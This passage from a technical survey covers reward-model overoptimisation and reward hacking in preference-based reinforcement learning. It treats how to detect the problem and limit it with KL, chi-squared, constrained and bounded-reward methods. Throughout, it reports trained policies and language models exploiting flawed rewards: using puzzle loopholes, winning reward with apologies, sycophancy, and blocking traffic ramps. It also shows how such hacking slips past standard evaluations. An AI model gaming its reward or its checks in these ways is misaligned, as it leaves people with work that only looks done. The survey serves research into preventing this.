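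More recent work has moved towards continuous control. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human preferences for Lunar Lander and the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They replaced the usual training objective with one based on how well the reward's ranking of recordings agrees with a person's. This produced more successful landings in Lunar Lander than the usual objective or hand-tuned rewards, and more clearly distinct driving styles in Gran Turismo 7.

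Muslimani and colleagues used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, while Tien and colleagues' learned reward failed badly in a version with four discrete actions. The type of action evidently doesn't decide the outcome by itself. However, Muslimani and colleagues compared training objectives, not weak and strong optimisation, so their study can't show how robust either kind of task is.

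### Why these results cannot be compared directly

The table lists the main differences between five sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Actions | Comparisons | Reward model | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Continuous | 700 | Updated | TRPO |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Discrete | 5,500 | Updated | A2C |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Discrete | Up to 6,800 | Updated or frozen | DQfD |
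| Klissarov and colleagues, NetHack | Discrete | 500,000 | Frozen | PPO |
| Bakshi and Bose, robots | Continuous | 300 to 2,000 | Mostly frozen | Planner |

Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the task. When Ibarz and colleagues repeated six Atari games without expert recordings, they replaced the earlier study's policy-gradient method with an optimiser that learns action values. Their policy scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the earlier one scored 0, but 5,800 in Q\*bert, where the earlier one scored 13,000. The label counts were similar (6,800 and 5,500), so the change of optimiser alone may have reversed which game looked harder for preference learning.

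Whether the reward model is frozen or updated matters just as much. Some Atari tests used a frozen reward model, as Bakshi and Bose's arm experiments did, and they failed in a similar way even though Atari actions are discrete.

Some tasks are also harder whatever the reward. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded in 11.3% of attempts on the four tasks that required high precision, and its average on the other 22 works out at about 53%. It succeeded in 73.2% of attempts on short tasks and 27.3% on long ones. There was no preference-trained reward model to exploit. The researchers blame long movements between observations and the difficulty of judging from images where objects touch.

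Length has a similar effect on tasks that involve no movement. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine language models follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Their average success rate fell from 80% on 2-step chains to 10% on 16-step chains. Most of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better on long chains. Again, the study used no learned reward. If policies trained on such tasks with a learned reward showed the same decline, researchers could easily blame the reward model.

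Harder tasks can also lead to more exploitation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five language models played three puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes. Most models used the loopholes more often when the puzzles got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. A precise task might therefore show more reward hacking just because honest success is rarer.

A brief search of recent preprints found no study that varies horizon, precision and strategic depth while keeping the labels and optimiser the same, though one may exist. The closest match was *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which covers gridworlds and continuous robot control and includes policies trained on the true reward for comparison. But its environments contain planted false rewards, and it uses different optimisers for discrete and continuous actions.

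*SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking on programming tasks of different lengths. The measure reached at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solutions had fewer than 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on tasks with more than 25,000. Reward hacking can thus get much worse with length even where physical precision plays no part, although these rewards did not come from preferences.

Two of the robot results are also hard to explain by precision alone. On Bakshi and Bose's window task, search helped even though most of the states the arm visited were outside the labelled data. Luo and colleagues' policy failed by opening the wrong drawer.

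### An experiment that could settle the question

A suitable test would vary three properties of one simulated task and keep everything else the same. An arm could place pegs in holes, for example:

- Horizon: the arm places 2 pegs or 20, with the same number of control steps per peg.
- Precision: a peg fits if it arrives within 20 mm of the centre, or only within 2 mm.
- Strategic depth: the arm can place the pegs in any order, or only a few orders work because a tall peg blocks the holes behind it.

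Combining these gives eight versions of the task. In each, researchers would start from a policy with the same success rate, train reward models on the same number of comparisons, freeze them, and optimise with the same algorithm over the same range of optimisation strengths. As a control, they would also run that algorithm on the true reward in each version. If the policy trained on the true reward can't solve a version, the results from that version can't be used to assess learned rewards.

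Suppose the starting policy succeeds 20% of the time and the control reaches 80%, a possible improvement of 60 percentage points. With the learned reward, success peaks at 60% and then falls to 40% under stronger optimisation. The reward model therefore prevents a third of the possible improvement even at the peak, and overoptimisation removes another third. Dividing each loss by the possible improvement makes easy and hard versions comparable. The highest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate, so the researchers should locate the peak in one set of runs and measure it in another.

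This test would still leave two possible explanations. Precise tasks may produce worse reward models, or equally bad reward models may do more harm in precise tasks. To separate these, the researchers could repeat the experiment without labels, adding artificial errors to the true reward. They would adjust the errors so that their spread among the optimiser's candidates is the same in all eight versions. If precise tasks lose more only when the reward model learns from comparisons, the problem lies in learning the reward. If they also lose more with artificial errors, the task itself magnifies the errors.

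The artificial errors would also let the researchers test the value-gap argument directly. The policy should never prefer a wrong order of pegs if every error is smaller than the gap in value between the best and second-best orders, divided by twice the number of scores. Larger errors may make it choose wrongly, and in the 20-peg version smaller errors per step should be enough to cause this, unless the gap grows in proportion to the number of scores.

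The length of the exploit also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues changed their box-pushing grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, they could optimise over a longer horizon before the policy learned to cheat. Enlarging the whole grid, which lengthened both the intended solution and the exploit, made no qualitative difference. A longer task may also make cheating harder, so researchers who vary task length should record how many steps the shortest successful exploit takes in each version.

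Each version needs many separately trained reward models, because the effect of overoptimisation depends on the particular flaw. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four environments, and only five lowered the true reward. If the share of the improvement lost to overoptimisation has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between reward models, an experiment with 20 reward models per version, or 160 in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 11 points between long and short tasks. It would have the same chance of detecting that precision does more damage in long tasks than in short ones only if the damage differed by about 22 points.

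Two smaller additions would address the remaining confounds. Repeating the experiment with the same number of labels spread over training would show whether new comparisons help some versions more than others. Limiting the arm to a small set of movements in the versions with wide holes would test whether continuous actions matter when the task needs little precision. Computed labels would be enough for the first round, but human labellers would have to repeat at least part of it, because they may find a 2 mm error much harder to see than a peg in the wrong place.

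The hypothesis predicts larger losses in the long, precise versions with little strategy than in the long, strategic versions with wide holes.

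## Detecting overoptimisation

Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, doesn't test the model on the behaviour that optimisation produces. For example, Bakshi and Bose's drawer model with a held-out accuracy of 0.88 gave the planner's proposals scores that had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If scores and returns follow a joint normal distribution, the model would order about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

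The held-out pairs were probably easier to compare than the planner's 256 proposals, which are all variations on a single plan. Many of the held-out clips came from runs in which the researchers had added varying amounts of noise, from none to a lot, to the robot's actions, so a typical pair might contain a competent attempt and a clumsy one.

Results on labelled data can also be too pessimistic. For Hopper, the scores of single steps in the labelled data had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward, but the correlation across the planner's proposals was 0.66. Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can also perform very differently. A drawer model that scored camera images reached 0.87, and one that used the simulator's state reached 0.88, but hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs with the image model and 11 of 20 with the state model.

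### Judging the optimised policy

The most direct check is to save the policy at several points during optimisation and see whether the true reward falls as the reward model's score rises. A simulator can measure the true reward for some robots, but in other cases people have to judge new samples.

Human judgements are expensive. Suppose people prefer one version's answers to the reference policy's 60% of the time, and a later version's only 50% of the time. A developer needs about 380 comparisons for each version to detect this decline four times out of five.

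*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises two further problems. The outcome depends on the training algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward model, so a bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault. And if human approval is used for both training and evaluation, the same errors will tend to affect both. A labeller who mistook a gripper in front of an object for one holding it will probably make the same mistake during evaluation. A second camera or a contact sensor would give more independent evidence.

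Detection also depends on what the evaluation counts. The success rate did not reveal overoptimisation in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, and even their count of wrong-object failures excluded episodes in which the robot opened both drawers. With these included, the share of episodes in which the upper drawer opened further rose by 15.7 percentage points after training on Robometer and by 5.0 after training on true completion.

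### Ranking the policy's own behaviour

A cheaper test is to ask whether the reward model correctly ranks the options that the optimiser is choosing among. Bakshi and Bose took 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, ranked each pair by true return, and counted the share $c$ that the reward model ordered the same way. Under joint normality, the correlation between score and true return is

$$\rho=\sin\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big)$$

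If the reward model orders 50% of pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is 0. At 60% it is 0.31, and at 75% it is 0.71. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.36 if the model orders 52 correctly, and from about 0.43 to 0.84 if it orders 73 correctly. So 100 pairs are enough to tell a good reward model from a useless one, but too few to tell a slightly useful one from a useless one.

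In most of these tests the simulator supplied the ranking, but on a real robot a person would have to. When the two researchers ranked pairs themselves on the drawer task, each judged about 70% of them to be ties. Leaving out the ties makes the reward model look better than it is, because the remaining pairs are the clearer ones. When one researcher's answers determined how hard the planner searched, with a reward model trained on the same researcher's labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. After a correction for ties, it opened in all 10. It also opened in all 10 with the other researcher's answers, which led the planner to search very little.

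If the judge makes mistakes independently of the reward model, the measured correlation will be lower, which is the safer error. Mistakes that the judge and the reward model share can raise it, so the judge should preferably be someone who did not label the training data.

Developers also have to repeat the test as the policy changes. In every setting where the planner exploited its reward model, except HalfCheetah, the model ranked proposals less accurately in the states that hard search reached than in those the reference policy visited.

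### Score, distance and internal signals

Plotting the reward model's score against the KL divergence takes almost no extra work. The plot shows how far the policy has moved and whether the score is still rising, but a rising score is as consistent with real improvement as with overoptimisation.

Luo and colleagues' experiments with a second starting policy for the drawer task illustrate this. Training on Robometer raised the average Robometer score by 0.061 and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Training on true completion raised the score by 0.056 but reduced these failures by 1.6 points. The KL divergence was no more informative, because policies moved about equally far whether or not the reward increased these failures.

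A developer can't rely on a fixed safe distance either, because the decline began at different distances in Bakshi and Bose's tasks. To find where the true reward peaks, the developer has to measure it at several distances, which brings back the work of judging the policy directly.

Without new labels, another sign of overoptimisation in a planner is that searching harder raises the scores of its plans but lowers the score of what the robot actually does. This happened on the plate task but not on the drawer task with computed labels, so the absence of this sign is only weak evidence against overoptimisation.

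*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) suggests detecting overoptimisation from the policy's hidden states (its internal activations). The paper compares a language model's hidden states while it processes eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, and finds that the two groups differ clearly. In one example, the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Sixteen responses are too few to estimate how often such a detector would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Someone also has to identify the overoptimised examples first.

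### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points often disagree about unfamiliar behaviour. A developer can measure this disagreement at every step without collecting labels, but the measurement misses mistakes the models share. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement among five reward models underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

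Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, and disagreement measures only the independent part. A factor of 2.8 then means that the shared part makes up 87% of the error variance. Training fifty models instead of five on the same comparisons would not reveal the shared part.

The results suggest that disagreement between reward models helps detect overoptimisation when the optimiser reaches unfamiliar states that some of the models overrate. But when the planner kept pursuing plans that never succeeded, as it did with the human drawer labels, the models tended to agree, so low disagreement is weak evidence of safety.

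### Training a new policy from scratch

A policy can behave well even though the final reward model is bad. When the two are trained together, earlier comparisons may steer the policy away from bad behaviour that the final model would reward. Training a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games, can expose the reward model's faults.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes such failures more likely. They trained reward models for HalfCheetah on 2,000 computed comparisons and varied the original policy's training time between rounds of comparison, up to 8 million steps in total. For each training time, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each model.

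Training the original policy for longer raised its true return but lowered that of the new policies. McKinney and colleagues think this is because a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so few of the reward model's training comparisons show how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn.

In a gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them, some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the original policy, and almost as many did much worse. When new policies were trained on the average of five reward models, none did worse. The original policies performed about equally well in both cases, so evaluating only those would not have revealed the difference.

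The test requires at least one more full training run and a way to measure true return. Failing it matters most if the developer wants to reuse the reward model with a new policy or a stronger algorithm. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that failure may not matter to someone who only needs the existing policy in its training environment. They found no such effect of longer practice in a smaller gridworld, and they computed all their comparisons from simple true rewards.

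### Which failures score well?

Luo and colleagues' check looks for trouble before training starts:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with, and flag the reward model if the failures score higher.

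Two episodes compete if the policy could produce one in place of the other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode, so step 4 compares it with the average of all episodes. In the stacking task, stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one, so the relevant comparison is with successes.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing episodes | Prediction |
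|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | More failures |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | More failures |
| Drawer, Robometer on re-rendered videos | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | More failures |
| The same, Robometer on re-rendered videos | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase |

Luo and colleagues tried the check on nine studies, and the predictions held in all nine, although they made two of the predictions after training. The check used 120 to 512 labelled episodes, compared with 5,040 episodes for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label the videos.

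Robometer's overall accuracy of 85.0% at scoring successes above failures hid its weakness on wrong-object failures because these were a minority. The starting policy for the drawer produced 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

$$0.850\approx\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914$$

Wrong-object failures make up only 17% of the weight in the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, the figure would still have been 0.76.

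A reward model that ranks every success above every wrong-object failure can still make those failures more common if they score better than the many attempts that get nowhere. In the restricted drawer experiments, where training chose among 24 random inputs, the change in the frequency of wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and that of all episodes, and 0.10 with Robometer's accuracy at ranking successes above them. Luo and colleagues note that the same condition predicts when RLHF will make a language model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

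The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss new ones that may appear during training. Comparing averages is also exact only for weak optimisation, because the result of strong optimisation depends more on which outcomes have the highest scores.

### Do benchmarks predict the result?

Developers often choose between language reward models by their accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the true reward, and optimised a policy against each of the others. If optimising the "true" reward gained 10 points and optimising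 another model gained 6, that model kept 60% of the possible gain.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy usually helped, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Under stronger selection, scores on one choice of "true" reward barely fell, while scores on another fell noticeably for nearly every reward model.

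Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Taking the test answers from the language model to be optimised did not consistently help. Samples from a model before optimisation don't show what it will produce afterwards, so this need not contradict the planner results. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, which is probably the quality range where a strongly optimised policy operates.

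Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs using 14 published reward models for mathematics. They fitted one curve to the true reward and another to the reward model's score, both against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Their degree of overoptimisation, $\gamma$, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. For example, if the true reward is $d-0.25d^2$ and the score is $d$, then $\gamma$ is 0.5 for $d$ from 0 to 2. The true reward never falls over this range, so a positive $\gamma$ doesn't necessarily mean that the true reward has declined.

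Measuring $\gamma$ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with less compute. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ four of the test designs explained when the true reward was the correctness of answers.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
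| Written by people | From GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% | 1% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From GPT-4 without RLHF | 18% | 12% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 94% | 84% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the correct answer by length or style. Using more varied answers from several models made the test much more predictive.

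A test that closely predicted $\gamma$ was not always the best predictor of a trained policy's results. One test design explained close to 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in those results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing benchmarks solely to match $\gamma$. Their results come from mathematics, which has objectively correct answers, so they may not carry over to tasks where people disagree.

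Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, observe that progress in evaluating reward models has not made them correspondingly effective in later use.

### Whole episodes and short clips

For control tasks, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of recorded behaviour agrees with a person's. It needs no true reward. For each pair, the reward function prefers the recording with the higher return. If $P$ pairs agree with the person's ranking, $Q$ disagree, $X_0$ are ties only for the reward function and $Y_0$ are ties only for the person, the coefficient is

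$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Kendall's tau-b measures how closely the reward model's ranking of recordings matches a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the two agree on seven pairs, disagree on one, and only the person calls another two ties, tau-b is 0.67. Without ties, it is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.6. Tau-b therefore shares a weakness with held-out accuracy. A high value on one set of recordings is little evidence that the reward model correctly ranks behaviour missing from that set.

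Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed successfully 63% of the time when practitioners could see the coefficient and 20% when they couldn't. The result is promising for choosing a reward function, but the sample was small and the study did not test whether the coefficient detects overoptimisation.

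Comparing full recordings is especially useful for long tasks, where small losses add up. Suppose a policy now earns 0.01 units less true reward per step than it used to, and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They would prefer the old policy in 56% of comparisons of 25-step clips, but in 88% of comparisons of whole 200-step episodes. Distinguishing these figures from chance takes about 250 clip comparisons or 7 episode comparisons. The episode comparisons also require less viewing, at 2,800 steps in total compared with about 12,400. However, people may judge long recordings less consistently than the formula assumes.

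Short tests can also miss losses that come later. Bakshi and Bose measured the true gain from choosing among the planner's 20-step proposals and added it up over an episode. On the drawer task, the total was −151 with 500 computed labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 for the true reward. Ranking the proposals would therefore have shown that both reward models were faulty. On the plate task, the total was positive because the loss came after those 20 steps, so the reward model would have passed the same test.

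Clip comparisons are still necessary because a judgement of a whole episode doesn't show where the policy went wrong. If the robot fails to open a drawer, clips of the arm near the handle can show whether the reward model gives a higher reward for pulling in front of the handle than for grasping it. The clips should come from the current policy's episodes and include the endings, so that the comparisons cover the behaviour that lost the reward.

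## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

When the true reward rises and then falls during training, the simplest remedy is to keep the version of the policy saved at the peak. This early stopping works with any training method, but it requires measuring the true reward often enough to find the peak. Other methods change what the optimiser maximises, so that it stops sooner by itself or stays closer to behaviour that the reward model can score reliably.

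### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the price of each nat of divergence. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's answers are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under this objective then lies $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats away, which is 2 nats for $\beta$ = 0.5 and 8 nats for $\beta$ = 0.25. The penalty therefore sets a stopping distance, but nothing in the formula ensures that this distance is where the true reward peaks.

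Gao and colleagues tried several penalties with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would. At a given distance, penalised policies earned a higher score from the reward model but no higher gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore used no penalty in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

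Their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence measures any change in behaviour, whether or not it matters. A policy's divergence can grow through changes that affect neither score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

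### Stopping each reward at a useful level

Developers sometimes combine several rewards that each measure one quality of the text, and these rewards may stop being useful guides at different scores. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which the true reward falls. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of the true reward, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

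Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each reward at its proxy point:

$$\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)=\theta_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's expected score on reward $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the proxy point. The algorithm gives each reward an adjustable weight, which rises while $v_i$ is below $\theta_i$ and falls while $v_i$ is above it. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down.

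This method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights when both had the same number of preliminary runs for tuning. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, performance rose faster at first but levelled off sooner at a lower value, while thresholds 10% too high let training push the rewards past the point where they were useful. The best pair of thresholds also differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the rewards were correlated.

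Finding the thresholds requires access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues also saved computation by searching for them during a single training run, but the search still had to query the true reward. Neither of their rewards came from preference comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, again using a gold model to find the threshold.

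A threshold on the score also doesn't control how the policy reaches it. In the second drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, two kinds of training raised the Robometer score by almost the same amount, but one made wrong-object failures more common and the other made them rarer.

### Bounded rewards

Another approach is to make very high scores hardly worth pursuing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score $\hat r$ of the policy's answer with the score $\hat r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer to the same prompt, and trains the policy on

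$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r-\hat r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The reward can be defined as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores of the policy's answer and a reference answer. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer. Raising the score from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 points above adds only 0.016. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 also removes the worst effect of heavy-tailed errors, because errors in 1% of answers can raise the average reward by at most 0.01, however large they are.

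Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using PPO and a reward model that was about 70% accurate on held-out data. The table gives the trained models' win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, and the win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate after one pass through the data (%) | Win rate of the best saved version (%) |
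|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

(They chose the best versions on a separate test set, which is how PAR's final version could beat its best one.)

Bounding the reward therefore prevented the collapse but did not produce a better policy than early stopping could have. Its benefit is that the developer has more time to stop training. Clipping probably failed because the running mean rises with the scores and keeps raising the limit. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also failed when training continued for a second pass, but PAR did not.

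Even so, Fu and colleagues say that reward hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough. The slope of the PAR reward becomes very small at high scores but never reaches zero, so the policy still gains by raising its score. PAR has no effect on best-of-N, because it leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged.

### Why chi-squared regularisation is stricter

Let $w$ be the factor by which the optimised policy has made an output more likely than it was under the reference policy. The KL and chi-squared divergences are then

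$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]\qquad\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]-1$$

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raises an answer's probability over the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the factor itself. The table compares the two penalties when a policy starts to produce some answer 1% of the time.

| How often the reference policy gave the answer | Factor $w$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
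|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |

Between the last two rows, KL roughly doubles while chi-squared grows a hundredfold. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised its average score by 10 with a KL divergence of 0.002 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about ten million.

Rare answers should be penalised heavily because the reward model was trained on few of them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if a reward model has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers, its average error on the optimised policy's answers is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. This bound is 1.4 times the original error for the second row of the table and ten times for the third.

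The two penalties also differ in how much they let the policy change. If scores range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times more likely. Under a chi-squared penalty, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$ times. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible answers. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5, and nearly all the rest of the time it gives a worthless one. The other two answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, are rare and never appear in the comparisons. The reward model happens to confuse them.

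Suppose each rare answer has a probability of 0.5%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under a KL penalty, the optimised policy gives the wrong rare answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. Under Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, it gives that answer 3% of the time and earns 0.47. Using the best $\beta$ for each penalty narrows the gap, with rewards of about 0.42 and 0.48. As the rare answers become rarer, the chi-squared policy approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially faster than the KL policy does.

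Their method, $\chi$PO, makes a small change to direct preference optimisation, replacing $\log w$ with $w+\log w$ in the training formula. The logarithm keeps a KL term in the penalty, which the derivation needs. Given enough comparisons, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This holds only if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the network can represent the ideal regularised policy. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities unknown in advance, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from the data. Their analysis covers single answers rather than long episodes.

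In practice, the shape of the penalty may matter less than how far the optimiser can move under it. When Bakshi and Bose replaced their planner's exponential weights with chi-squared weights, true return was similar at the same KL distance, so the new weights helped mainly by reducing that distance. At the hardest search setting, the new weights raised the return on HalfCheetah from 262 to 364 but left the return on the drawer task about the same, at 480 compared with 504.

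### Regularising the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends this approach to tasks with many steps. It defines a learned or hand-written reward as a reasonable proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

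The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second requires the return to fall below the reference policy's, which overoptimisation does not. If the reference policy earns 412 and harder search lowers the return from 480 to 430, the search has overoptimised but is not reward hacking in this sense. If the return drops to 262, the search is also reward hacking, because the reference policy earns more.

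The definition fits five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues examined. One uses Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, where average speed correlates with short journeys as long as cars drive like humans, but the correlation disappears when the optimised policy blocks the on-ramps. The other four are setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient, training a language model, and watering tomatoes in a gridworld where a sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

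Their remedy compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. If $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the optimised and reference policies, then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

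Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are the average true and proxy reward per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Suppose the correlation between the rewards is 0.6. If the policy's $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference policy is 1 and it gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward, its true reward rises by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations, the lower bound is −0.17, so the true reward may have fallen.

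Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise $\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. The penalty can prevent reward hacking but doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the safest policy may be the reference policy itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

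Penalising changes in action probabilities is not enough to prevent overoptimisation in long tasks. In the insulin task, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the optimised policy tends to give slightly less at each step. Each dose is close to the reference policy's, but the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The same happens with the cart that drifts slightly at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward.

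A penalty on occupancy is harder to compute, because nobody has a formula for how often a policy reaches each state. The method therefore trains a second network to distinguish the optimised policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output is used to estimate how much more common each state and action is under the optimised policy, and a corresponding penalty is subtracted from the reward. The estimate is least reliable for states that the reference policy rarely visits, and the bound does not apply to states it never visits.

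The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
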